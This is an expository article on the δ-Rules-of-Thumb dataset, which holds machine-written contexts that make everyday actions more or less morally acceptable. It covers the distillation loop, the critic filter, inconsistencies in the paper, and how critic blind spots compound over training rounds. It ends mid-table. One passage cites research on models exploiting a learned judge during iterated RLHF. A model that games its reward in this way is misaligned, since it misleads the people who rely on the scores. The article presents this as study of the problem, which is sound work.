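# Training language models to generate contexts that change moral judgments

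## Moral judgments that change with context

Defeasible moral reasoning is the task of finding circumstances that make an action more or less morally acceptable and explaining why. Researchers in natural language processing study it because a bare description of an action leaves out most of what people need to judge it. For example, setting a fire is ordinary at a barbecue, a crime when done for revenge, and reckless in a field of dry grass whatever the motive.

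In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer a passage) to write circumstances that change moral judgments. Their dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, contains 578,000 machine-written circumstances for 115,000 everyday actions.

In this work, an *action* is a short description of something a person does, without its circumstances, such as "setting a fire" or "letting your mom borrow your car". A *context* adds circumstances, such as a place, a motive, a relationship or a mixture of these. Camping makes setting a fire more acceptable, but camping in a field of dry grass does not. A *strengthening context* makes the action more morally acceptable, and a *weakening context* makes it less so. Each context comes with a *rationale*, a sentence that explains its effect, such as that a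 fire in dry grass could burn out of control.

Rao and colleagues prompted the model with an action and asked for a situation in which it is "more ethical" or "more unethical". They did not restrict the form of the context. By contrast, NormBank, an earlier dataset by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, limited contexts to categories such as settings and roles. ClarifyDelphi, a system by Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, elicited contexts through clarifying questions.

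A context can strengthen or weaken a moral judgment by a little or a lot. It *shifts* the judgment if it changes it by any amount, and *overturns* it if the change crosses the line between acceptable and unacceptable. For example, most people think it is nice to lend your mother your car. If she needs it to reach a job interview, lending it is even nicer, so the judgment shifts. If she is drunk, lending it is wrong, so the judgment is overturned.

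Context can reverse the majority's judgment of the same action. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) report how US residents judged people who want to skip a queue. Only 4 of 86 respondents would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip the queue, while 76 of 86 would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting.

Smaller shifts are probably more common, at least in language models. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with a family member. Most average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. In a small survey of 132 people, the average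 shifts were 8 to 12 points.

Sauter and Schirmer separately count reversals, in which the probability of breaking the rule crosses one half. A ten-point increase reverses the judgment of a model that starts at 45%, but not of one that starts at 20%. The two researchers also found that models that firmly kept the rules at the outset shifted about as much as the others. Whether a context reverses a judgment therefore depends heavily on the starting probability, and a large collection of contexts that shift judgments may contain few that reverse them.

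### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

The word "defeasible" comes from philosophy and logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but could be true while the conclusion is false. In the usual example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, because birds usually fly. On hearing that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the inference, although Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly. Deductive conclusions can't be withdrawn in this way, because if a conclusion φ follows deductively from premises Σ, it also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. Logicians call this property monotony. Defeasible reasoning lacks it, which is why the encyclopedia's companion entry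 is titled *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001).

Moral philosophers had noticed the same pattern in duties and reasons. In 1930 David Ross described prima facie obligations, which give good grounds for thinking that one ought to do something but can be overridden. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that a reason for an action in one context can be a reason against it in another. The pleasure an action gives is normally a reason to do it, but it becomes a reason against the action if people are enjoying someone else's suffering.

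The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished facts that give a reason to believe the opposite conclusion from facts that only break the usual link between premise and conclusion. The barbecue breaks the usual link, because fires are usually dangerous but this one is in a grill with someone watching it. Revenge gives a new reason against the fire, even if the fire is perfectly under control. δ-Rules-of-Thumb uses a single pair of labels for both kinds of fact, so any difference between them can appear only in the rationale.

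Current models still have trouble with defeasible reasoning. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine language models a series of facts about things with nonsense names, and asked after each new fact whether a conclusion still held. The nonsense names kept the models from relying on remembered facts about real birds and penguins. No model did well in every condition, and nearly all handled supporting facts more accurately than contrary ones. Several correctly labelled a new fact as weakening the conclusion and then gave the old conclusion anyway. A model may therefore recognize how a context affects a judgment without revising its own. This calls for some caution about δ-Rules-of-Thumb, which trains models to write contexts but does not test whether they revise their judgments.

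### Everyday rules and what they leave out

The actions in δ-Rules-of-Thumb come from Social-Chem-101, a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday conduct. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) defines a rule of thumb as a judgment of an action. In "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", the judgment is "it's rude" and the rest is the action.

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the rules in response to 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 of these were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another 30,000 were sentences from a corpus of short stories, and 12,000 were headings from the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules of the kind one might teach a five-year-old.

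Forbes and colleagues wanted the rules in Social-Chem-101 to apply to many situations. "It is rude to be selfish" was general enough, but a rule about sharing your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother was too specific. As a side effect, the rules leave out the circumstances of the situations they were written for. For example, one situation is punching a friend who stole from the narrator, and one of its rules is that it is unacceptable to injure a person. The rule leaves out both the theft and the friendship. This suits the later project well, because Rao and colleagues have a model invent new circumstances to add to the rules.

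Forbes and colleagues restricted the collection to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. They present its rules as a description of what people think, without claiming that these views are right.

### Contexts that people wrote

People had written contexts for the same kind of rule three years before δ-Rules-of-Thumb. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) built the dataset δ-NLI (defeasible natural language inference) by adding new information to three existing datasets. One of the three was Social-Chem-101, from which they randomly sampled 10,000 norms.

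For each norm, five crowdworkers each wrote one sentence to support it, as if continuing with "especially if", and one to undermine it, as if continuing with "unless". For the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses, the supporting context was that they have asked you to chip in, and the undermining one was that you are not financially stable enough to help. Workers had to describe a real-world situation and could not simply repeat or deny the norm. If nothing came to mind, they could tick "impossible". They produced about 96,000 contexts for some 9,900 norms. When other workers rated a sample independently of the writer's intention, they recognised 90% of the supporting contexts as supporting and 85% of the undermining ones as undermining.

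Rudinger and colleagues then fine-tuned several language models on these sentences. *Fine-tuning* means taking a model already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on examples of one task. The best of the models was GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Given a norm and a direction, it wrote a sentence that human raters judged to have the requested effect 68% of the time, compared with 87% for people and 34% for BART, another model.

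Later models narrowed the gap with people, at least on a related task. In *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote sentences to support or defeat claims about cause and effect. It scored 88% in a human evaluation, 4.5 points below people.

The 68% is not a direct baseline for δ-Rules-of-Thumb, because a δ-NLI context supports or undermines a stated norm, whereas a δ-Rules-of-Thumb context makes the action itself more or less acceptable. The labels agree when the norm describes the action as good. For example, if your mom is drunk, that undermines the norm "it's nice to let your mom borrow your car" and also makes lending her the car less acceptable.

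When a norm condemns an action, the same context has opposite labels in δ-NLI and δ-Rules-of-Thumb. For example, "It is rude to refuse help" loses its force if the help is a lift home from a driver who has been drinking, so this is a weakening context in δ-NLI. But it makes refusing more acceptable, so in δ-Rules-of-Thumb it is a strengthening context for the action "refusing help". The barbecue context likewise weakens "it's dangerous to set a fire" and makes setting the fire more acceptable. Combining the two datasets without reversing one set of labels for condemned actions would teach a model the wrong direction.

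A sentence can also change how acceptable an action seems while barely affecting the norm about it. One of the fine-tuned models in the δ-NLI study generated "You are in an emergency" as support for "It is rude to refuse help". Rudinger and colleagues classed it as neutral, presumably because an emergency doesn't make a refusal ruder. It could easily make the refusal more reckless, though, and a rater asked whether refusing help had become less acceptable might well say yes.

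### Writing many contexts and keeping a few

Judging a context was easier than writing one. Rudinger and colleagues also trained a small model to say whether a given context supported or undermined a norm. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for people, although the wording of the contexts gave away some of the answers. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the score can't be compared directly with the 68% for writing. Still, the result suggests that a model that is mediocre at writing contexts could produce good ones if it generated many and a second model filtered out the failures.

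The *critic* in δ-Rules-of-Thumb is a *classifier*, a model that sorts its inputs into fixed categories. It was trained on human ratings to score whether a context has the moral effect that the prompt requested, and a context is kept only if its score exceeds a set *threshold*.

The critic selects from contexts that the language model generates by *sampling*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities. Always taking the most likely one would give the same context every time, but sampling repeatedly for the action "setting a fire" produces different contexts, some better than others.

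The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *distillation* as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Rao and colleagues used GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as the teacher and Flan-T5, with 3 billion, as the student. They used GPT-3 only for the first batch of examples, because every call to it cost money. After that they relied on *self-distillation*, which trains a model on a selected part of its own output. The selection matters most, because a model trained on all of its output would also be trained on its mistakes.

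GPT-3 writes the first contexts and rationales, the critic removes the low-scoring ones, and the student trains on the rest. The student then writes contexts for new actions and trains on those that pass both the critic and a filter against repetition. After two such rounds, it writes contexts for the remaining actions, and only those that pass a stricter threshold enter the published dataset.

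## How the generate, filter and retrain loop works

The loop in δ-Rules-of-Thumb builds on a method that ran only once. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write millions of statements about everyday causes and effects, used a critic to remove the bad ones, and trained a much smaller model on the rest. Rao and colleagues kept these steps but had the small model write every batch after the first, and they added a filter against repetition.

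### The one-pass method

West and colleagues wanted a machine-written counterpart to ATOMIC, a human-written collection of what tends to come before and after everyday events. Each entry pairs an event with an inference. For example, if X steals his grandfather's sword, his grandfather punishes him. Some entries describe an obstacle to the event, such as "X sings a song unless X can't remember the lyrics." These resemble defeasible contexts, but they concern what happens rather than whether it is acceptable.

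GPT-3 wrote 165,000 events from prompts that each contained ten events written by people. A smaller, cheaper version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences per event for each of seven relations, such as causes, effects and obstacles, producing about 11.6 million inferences. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.5 million. West and colleagues put the cost at about $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for some 600,000 comparable entries written by people.

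Human raters accepted 78.5% of the machine-written entries and 86.8% of the human-written ones. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected ratings of 10,000 machine-written entries and used them to train and test a critic. When the critic removed the worst fifth of the collection, raters accepted 88.4% of what was left. When it kept only 2.5 million entries, they accepted 96.4%.

Strict filtering discards many good entries. At these acceptance rates, the full collection held about 5.1 million acceptable entries and the strictest version about 2.4 million, so roughly two thirds of the entries the critic removed were acceptable. This loss hardly matters when an entry costs a tenth of a cent. δ-Rules-of-Thumb also depends on entries being cheap enough to generate that good ones can be thrown away.

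West and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL on the entries and tested it on new events. Raters accepted 87.5% of its inferences when it was trained on only the most strictly filtered entries, and 78.4% when it was trained on all of them. GPT-3, prompted as before, scored 73.3%. The smaller model therefore outperformed its teacher even without the critic's filtering. This may be because it specialised in one task, but nobody tested that explanation.

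The word "symbolic" in the method's name means that knowledge passes from one model to the other as readable text. In older forms of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer y. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy

H(P_t, P_s) = −Σ_y P_t(y) log P_s(y),

where P_t is the teacher's probability and P_s the student's. A program can compute this sum for a classifier with ten labels, but a model that writes text could write an astronomical number of different answers. West and colleagues estimate the sum instead, by sampling texts from the teacher and training the student to give those texts a high probability. This requires only the teacher's output, which was all that OpenAI provided for GPT-3 in any case.

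Sampling also makes room for the critic. Let A(y) be 1 if the critic accepts a text and 0 if it doesn't. A student that trains only on accepted texts learns to match

P(y) ∝ P_t(y) · A(y),

which is the teacher's distribution with the rejected texts cut out and the rest scaled up. The critic can't contribute a text that the teacher would never have written. It can only make the acceptable part of the teacher's output more common in the student's.

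By 2023, other groups had already extended the single pass into repeated rounds. One of them built I2D2, a system that writes general statements about everyday things. In a repeated round, the student replaces the teacher in the formula and learns from those of its own outputs that pass the filter.

### GPT-3 writes the first batch

For δ-Rules-of-Thumb, Rao and colleagues set aside 6,000 of the actions in Social-Chem-101 for testing. They left out the accompanying judgments, so the prompt includes "setting a fire" but not that it's dangerous.

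Each prompt asks GPT-3 for a "more ethical" or "more unethical" situation and a reason, in a fixed format with one field for each. The prompt contains no worked examples. Rao and colleagues tried adding them, but the prompt performed well without them, and each request was cheaper because the text was shorter.

They used a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003 and drew its replies by *nucleus sampling* with p = 0.9. At each step, this method collects the most likely next words until their probabilities add up to 90%, then draws one of them at random. This keeps the replies varied but excludes the thousands of very unlikely words that would make the sentence incoherent. Two further settings made GPT-3 less likely to repeat words.

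Rao and colleagues asked for two contexts in each direction for 60,000 actions. That should give 240,000 contexts, but they report 212,000 and don't explain the difference. They kept the 85,000 contexts that the critic scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The critic takes the action, the direction and the context as input, but not the rationale. In an early check, only about half of the contexts were good, but when the context was good, more than 90% of the rationales were good too. Rao and colleagues therefore focused on the contexts. A rationale enters the training data whenever its context passes, even if the rationale is poor.

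They then trained Flan-T5 on the 85,000 examples that passed the filter, going through the data three times. The input has the form "Action: setting a fire. Modifier: more unethical." The output starts with "Update:" and the context, followed by "Explanation:" and the rationale. Flan-T5 generates text from left to right, so it produces the context before the rationale. Generating the rationale first might lead to better contexts, but Rao and colleagues didn't test that order.

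### The student takes over

For the first round, Rao and colleagues drew new actions from Social-Chem-101, and the student wrote ten contexts in each direction for every action. The critic again removed those that scored 0.8 or less. A second filter removed a context if it and an earlier one implied each other. This left 434,000 contexts with their rationales, and the student trained on them for another three passes.

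The student started this training from its current parameters and used only the new contexts that had passed the filter. Rao and colleagues left GPT-3's 85,000 examples out of both rounds and added them back only when assembling the published dataset. Training on a context makes the student more likely to write similar ones, so the next batch should contain more contexts that the critic accepts. Rao and colleagues call this self-imitation learning. In a second round, with more new actions, 466,000 contexts passed the filter, and the student trained on those.

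The whole procedure fits into a few lines. Where the published text and the published pseudocode disagree, this version follows the text.

```
pool ← actions from Social-Chem-101

batch   ← 60,000 actions taken out of pool
D0      ← GPT-3 writes 2 contexts per direction for each action;
          keep those with critic score > 0.8
student ← train Flan-T5 on D0

for round = 1, 2:
    batch    ← new actions taken out of pool
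    written  ← student writes 10 contexts per direction for each action
    D[round] ← keep those with critic score > 0.8, then drop repeats
    student  ← train student on D[round]

written ← student writes contexts for 94,000 further actions
release ← from D0, D[1], D[2] and written,
          keep those with critic score > 0.96 and drop repeats
final student ← train on release
```

Every action leaves the pool once a model has written contexts for it. The student therefore never retries an action for which all its contexts failed, and any improvement shows up only on new actions.

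The student writes twenty contexts for each action, and each context that passes the filter becomes a training example. An action with fifteen surviving contexts therefore supplies fifteen times as many examples as an action with one, so each round gives more weight to actions for which it is easy to write contexts that pass. Rao and colleagues don't correct for this, and it may leave the student weakest on the actions whose acceptability is hardest to change.

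### The final pass and its stricter threshold

For the published dataset, the student from the second round wrote contexts for another 94,000 actions. Rao and colleagues added these to the earlier training sets, raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.96 and removed repeats. They trained the final student on the remaining 578,000 contexts, which covered 115,000 actions.

Rao and colleagues don't report how many actions they used in the two rounds, but their other figures allow an estimate. On the test actions, an average of 5.63 out of ten contexts from the first student were distinct and passed the critic. At that rate, 434,000 surviving contexts correspond to about 77,000 pairs of an action and a direction, or about 39,000 actions. The same calculation gives about 40,000 actions for the second round. They also report how large the training sets would have been without the repetition filter,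 and those sizes give almost the same estimates.

| Stage | Writer | Actions | Contexts written | Contexts kept | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | GPT-3 | 60,000 | 212,000 | 85,000 | 0.8 |
| Round 1 | first student | about 39,000 (estimate) | about 770,000 (estimate) | 434,000 | 0.8 |
| Round 2 | student after round 1 | about 40,000 (estimate) | about 800,000 (estimate) | 466,000 | 0.8 |
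| Final pass | student after round 2 | 94,000 | about 1.9 million (estimate) | 578,000, including earlier stages | 0.96 |

The estimate for the final pass assumes ten contexts per direction, as in earlier rounds. On these figures, the models wrote about 3.7 million contexts, and roughly one in six reached the dataset.

The stricter threshold removed many of the contexts the student models were trained on. The three training sets together held 985,000 contexts, and at least 407,000 of them are missing from the release, or more if the final pass contributed any of the released contexts. GPT-3 wrote at most 85,000 of the released contexts, or 15%.

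Many actions also disappeared. The first batch and the final pass covered 154,000 actions, and the estimates for the two rounds bring the total to about 233,000. Only 115,000 are in the dataset, which suggests that about half of the actions lost all their contexts. Rao and colleagues don't describe the missing actions. If they are mostly actions whose acceptability hardly depends on circumstances, the dataset makes everyday morality look more flexible than it is.

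### One action from start to finish

The following example is invented, including the scores. Suppose that the action "reading your sister's diary" comes up in the first round. The student writes ten contexts that are supposed to make it more ethical and ten that are supposed to make it less so. Five of the first ten might fare like this:

| Invented context for "more ethical" | Critic score | Training set for round 1 | Published dataset |
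|---|---|---|---|
| Your sister is missing and you are looking for clues | 0.98 | kept | kept |
| You are looking for clues because your sister is missing | 0.97 | removed as a repeat | absent |
| She asked you to check it for spelling mistakes | 0.91 | kept | removed by the stricter threshold |
| The diary has a blue cover | 0.31 | removed by the critic | absent |
| You are curious about her secrets | 0.04 | removed by the critic | absent |

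The student trains on the contexts about the missing sister and the spelling mistakes, along with those that passed the filter for the other actions in the round. It then writes contexts for new actions, such as listening to a flatmate's phone call. If the training has worked, it is now more likely to write about emergencies and permission, and less likely to write about the colour of things.

The diary example is not used again until Rao and colleagues assemble the dataset. The critic's scores for its contexts are unchanged, but the threshold is now higher. The sister's permission, arguably the best of the five justifications, scored 0.91, so it is left out of the release even though it helped to train the student. If the diary had come up in the first batch instead, GPT-3 would have written only two contexts in each direction, and quite possibly neither of the two justifications would have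 mentioned permission.

### Where the text and the pseudocode differ

Rao and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of how the student produced its ten contexts. In the main text, they write that it used nucleus sampling, but their pseudocode takes the ten best "beams", a term from *beam search*. This method extends several promising beginnings of a text and keeps the most probable ones at each step. It returns the same ten texts every time for a given input, and they often differ by only a few words. The main text is probably right, because it gives the exact sampling setting, and the tests of the students used the same one.

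The order of the filters also differs, which can change the result. In the main text, the critic runs first, and the repetition filter compares only the contexts that passed. In the pseudocode, the repetition filter runs first. Suppose the student writes two versions of the context about the missing sister, a clumsy one that scores 0.78 and then a better one that scores 0.85. If the critic runs first, it removes the clumsy version and the better one survives. In the pseudocode's order, the repetition filter removes the better version because it repeats the clumsy one, and the critic then removes the clumsy one as well.

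The pseudocode also has GPT-3 write ten contexts per direction and runs them through the repetition filter, while the main text mentions two contexts and only the critic as a filter. The total of 212,000 contexts for 60,000 actions is consistent with two per direction and rules out anything close to ten, unless most of them were repeats.

For comparison, Rao and colleagues trained a student on GPT-3's contexts without using the critic. Its training set contained 143,000 examples instead of 212,000, which fits neither description. Something other than the critic must have removed or set aside the other 69,000. The filter against repetition could have done so only if about two thirds of GPT-3's pairs of contexts were repeats, which seems high. The critic kept 40% of the first batch if it scored all 212,000 examples, but 59% if it scored only the 143,000.

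Two smaller gaps concern the students. The pseudocode omits the step that replaces the old student with the new one between rounds, although the main text makes clear that the second round starts from the first round's student. Neither the pseudocode nor the main text specifies whether the final student started from the original Flan-T5 or from the second round's student. In the second case, it would have had two more rounds of training than its training set suggests.

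### What the loop cost

Each student took about 28 hours to train on eight NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards, or 224 card-hours. At that rate, training four students in a row would take about 900 card-hours, but the true total is probably lower because the first student had less than a sixth as much data as the last. The critic took about three hours to train on a single older card. A university group could manage this amount of computing.

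Rao and colleagues don't report what they paid OpenAI, but the number of contexts they needed shows why they wanted to stop using GPT-3. By the estimates above, the student models generated about 3.5 million contexts, roughly sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Generating those with GPT-3 too would have raised the bill roughly in proportion, although a better model might have needed fewer attempts.

The critic's data contain 20,000 contexts with three ratings each, so people gave at least 60,000 ratings. Rao and colleagues aimed to pay them $15 an hour. Rating all 3.7 million contexts three times each would have taken about 11 million ratings.

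People can check a smaller collection by hand, without a critic. Sauter and Schirmer had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, write up to three variations of each of 680 moral dilemmas. They told it to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes fixed, so that they could trace a change in judgment to the emphasis of the description. They then reviewed the results for naturalness and feasibility, and kept 585 variations of 302 dilemmas. δ-Rules-of-Thumb has about a thousand times as many contexts, but most of them have never been read by a person, and a context may change anything about the situation.

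### What the release contains

The released contexts average 11.7 words, and there are about five for each action. Weakening contexts outnumber strengthening ones by 312,000 to 266,000. The students generated equal numbers of each, so weakening contexts must have passed the filter more often. Rao and colleagues sometimes give the dataset's size as 1.2 million entries, counting each context and its rationale separately.

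Three actions from the paper's tables give an idea of the contents, here with the contexts slightly shortened:

| Action | More acceptable if | Less acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting to be friends with my ex | the breakup was bad and my ex is now dating someone new | my ex and I have kids together |
| Flaking out on someone | the person has been harming themselves or someone else | the person is a close friend who is having a hard time and needs your support |
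| Telling someone to f*ck off | your friend has long been verbally abusive and manipulative towards you | you are in a professional setting |

The entries for the ex are convincing, and so are their rationales. Raising children together is harder when former partners aren't on friendly terms. The entry about flaking out is less convincing. It counts the person harming themselves in favour of flaking out, and the person being a friend who is having a hard time against it, but the same person may well fit both descriptions. The rationale for the first appeals to self-preservation and the person's safety, but letting down someone who is harming themselves could put them in more danger.

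When Rao and colleagues published their work in December 2023, they promised to release the dataset, the student models and the human ratings, and planned to limit access to researchers who signed an agreement. In April 2026, the lead author's account on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, listed the dataset, last updated in October 2023, but no models. Unless the student models are available elsewhere, other researchers would have to train their own.

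Later use of δ-Rules-of-Thumb is harder to trace. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026) and included it as one of many that reuse Social-Chem-101. They warn that such datasets inherit Social-Chem-101's weaknesses, above all its reliance on Reddit and on crowdworkers about whom little is known. They also list δ-Rules-of-Thumb among the few machine-written datasets that don't rely on closed commercial models, which is only partly true because GPT-3 wrote both the first batch and the critic's training examples.

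Clausen and colleagues see another problem with testing language models against labels from other language models. Testing whether a model judges as people do requires labels from people. In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, each label is the direction the prompt asked for, and only the critic has checked most of the labels. A model that disagrees with a label may be disagreeing with Flan-T5 and the critic but agreeing with most people. The dataset is therefore better suited to training models and supplying examples than to testing moral judgment, unless people first rate the contexts used in the test.

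## The critic that decides which contexts survive

Rao and colleagues used the critic to filter the contexts in δ-Rules-of-Thumb, and they also used its scores to compare their student models with each other and with GPT-4. A mistake in the critic can therefore damage the dataset and keep the evaluation from revealing the damage.

### Turning ratings into a classifier

To train the critic, Rao and colleagues had GPT-3 write about 20,000 contexts for 11,000 actions, and three crowdworkers rated each context. The workers read a sentence stating that the action is more ethical (or more unethical) when the context holds, followed by the rationale. They judged whether the context had the intended effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Rao and colleagues merged the last two into one label, "invalid", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

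The critic gives a low score both to contexts with no effect and to contexts with the opposite effect from their label, so the loop discards both. Merging the two cases loses some information, because switching the label would make a context with the opposite effect usable, whereas a context with no effect is useless under either label.

The critic is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-V3-Large, a language model that suits classification because it processes a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. Rao and colleagues added a small network that turns the model's output into a score. About three quarters of the rated contexts were valid, so they gave the invalid ones more weight in training. They trained on 80% of the data, used 10% to choose the settings and the threshold, and kept 10% for a final test.

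Unlike the critic, the raters had also read the rationale, which sometimes supplies the fact a context needs to change the moral judgment. In an invented example, a rater reads that taking food from a neighbour's fridge is more ethical when the neighbour is on holiday, because the neighbour asked you to finish what would spoil. The rater may well accept this, and the critic would then learn from the rating that a neighbour's absence makes taking their food more acceptable, although without the request it probably makes it less acceptable. Nobody has measured how often the critic is misled in this way.

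### Accuracy on the clear cases

On the test data, the critic gave the right label 86% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.92. F1 combines *precision*, the share of contexts labelled valid that really are valid, with *recall*, the share of valid contexts that the critic labels valid:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

These figures cover only contexts on which all three raters agreed. Rao and colleagues excluded the rest because the labels on those contexts were doubtful. This makes the test labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than filtering a batch, where the critic has to score doubtful contexts too.

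The figures also look less impressive next to a trivial rule. If three quarters of the contexts are valid, a program that always answers "valid" has an accuracy of 0.75 and an F1 of about 0.86. The share of valid contexts may be different among those on which all raters agreed, and the published scores suggest that it was higher. Let a be the share of test items that are valid and that the critic also labels valid, and let e be the share it gets wrong. Then

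F1 = 2a / (2a + e).

With an error rate e of 0.14 and an F1 of 0.92, the share of test items correctly labeled valid, a, is about 0.80. If the published scores were exact, at least 80% of the items would have been valid, and always answering "valid" would have scored at least 0.80 for accuracy and 0.89 for F1. Because the scores are rounded, the valid share could be as low as 73%, but it could also be well above 80%. The critic may be only slightly more accurate than a rule that accepts everything.

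A filter can work without high accuracy at one particular cut-off, as long as valid contexts score higher than invalid ones. The critic does better by this measure. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.98. Random scoring would give an area equal to the share of valid contexts, perhaps 0.8.

Rao and colleagues used the same curve to choose the threshold of 0.8, at which the critic kept about 80% of the valid contexts in the validation data and few of the invalid ones. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) gives evidence that losing valid examples does little harm. Its evidence comes from a similar loop, in which a model writes programs and trains on those that pass a check. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference to the model's later success rate, while letting in wrong programs at a dose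 of 25% lowered it by 1.58 percentage points.

### What the filter does to a batch

Three numbers determine how good the survivors are. Let v be the share of valid contexts in a batch, t the rate at which valid contexts pass the critic, and f the rate at which invalid ones pass. Out of all the contexts, a share vt is valid and passes, and a share (1 − v)f is invalid and passes. The valid share among the survivors is therefore

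vt / (vt + (1 − v)f).

People judged 54% of the base student's contexts valid. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic passes 80% of valid contexts (t = 0.8) and 20% of invalid ones (f = 0.2). Of 100 contexts, about 43 of the 54 valid ones and about 9 of the 46 invalid ones would pass. About 82% of the contexts that pass would then be valid.

The rates t and f affect this percentage only through their ratio. The filter multiplies the odds that a context is valid by t/f, which is 4 here. Halving both rates would halve the number of contexts that survive without changing the percentage that are valid.

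*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same reasoning for models that solve mathematical problems, with the simplification that every correct solution passes. The lower v is, the smaller the share of survivors that are valid. This matters for δ-Rules-of-Thumb because v differs from action to action. Suppose that hardly anything could make an action more acceptable, so only 5% of the student's attempts are valid. With the same critic, only 17% of the survivors are valid. Because the student makes ten attempts in each direction, two or three will probably pass, and most of those will be errors. Average quality can be high even when the dataset contains many such actions.

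### Why the same critic helps less in later rounds

The formula treats f as a fixed property of the critic, but f also depends on which mistakes the student makes. The critic detects some invalid contexts more easily than others. Filtering removes mainly the easily detected ones, so the student trains on the invalid contexts the critic misses and learns to write more like them.

The following invented example shows how quickly this can happen. The critic passes 80% of valid contexts, 5% of those with obvious errors and 75% of those with hidden errors. At first, 36 of every 100 contexts have obvious errors and 10 have hidden ones, which gives f = 0.2 as before. The student then imitates the surviving contexts perfectly.

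| Batch | Valid | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | f | Valid among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 36% | 10% | 0.20 | 82% |
| Second | 82% | 3% | 14% | 0.61 | 86% |
| Third | 86% | under 1% | 14% | 0.74 | 87% |

Filtering improves the first batch by 28 percentage points, the second by about 4 and the third by about 1. The critic is as good as before, but it has run out of errors it can detect. If hidden errors passed more often than valid contexts, say 95% of the time, their share would grow with every round and the student would eventually get worse.

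*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) covers the general case, in which a model checks a smaller model's answers and the smaller model trains on the result. The training signal depends only on the checker's verdicts, so training treats any error the checker misses as a correct answer.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes where such a loop ends up. It studies linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to data, because the model's distance from the truth can be calculated there. The checker accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to the checker's own estimate, which may be biased. The first round of filtering usually helps because it removes random errors. With more rounds and ever more data, the model converges on the checker's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. A stricter checker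 makes the model converge faster, but on the same estimate.

The same researchers saw a similar pattern in a model that draws handwritten digits. It started from 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own output that a checker scored as most realistic. With a good checker, the images improved rapidly and then levelled off, still somewhat worse than those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. With weak checkers, the improvement stopped early or reversed. δ-Rules-of-Thumb had only two rounds, so its student may have been far from this end point. But the result suggests that a higher threshold can't correct a bias in how the critic scores the validity of contexts.

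Smaller gains in later rounds don't prove that the critic has blind spots, because a model can apparently run out of easy improvements even with a reliable checker. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a training loop on tasks where a program can check every answer. On the easier tasks, the first round raised the success rate by 7.2 points and the second by 1.9. On the harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

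One remedy is to collect new ratings of the student's latest contexts and retrain the critic on them, much as I2D2 did with its own critic. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a similar remedy on instruction-following models, using a large scoring model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the scoring model compared pairs of new answers, and the researchers trained a small judge on the results. Retraining made the judge harder to exploit, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. For most variants, the gains faded after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Rao and colleagues trained their critic once, on GPT-3's contexts, and then used it on about 3.5 million contexts generated by another model.

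### The critic's scores and people's scores

Rao and colleagues tested each student by having it write its most likely context for each test action. They report the share of these contexts that the critic scored above 0.8, here called critic validity (c), and the share that human raters judged valid, here called human validity (h). The table adds the gap between them, c − h, and, in the last column, the smallest possible value of f, the rate at which contexts that people reject pass the critic. This minimum is (c − h)/(1 − h), and f equals it only if every context that people judge valid passes the critic.

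| Writer | Critic validity | Human validity | Gap in points | Smallest possible f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −3 | 0 |
| Student trained without the critic | 0.60 | 0.51 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Base student | 0.68 | 0.54 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Student after round 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.38 |
| Student after round 2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 17 | 0.45 |
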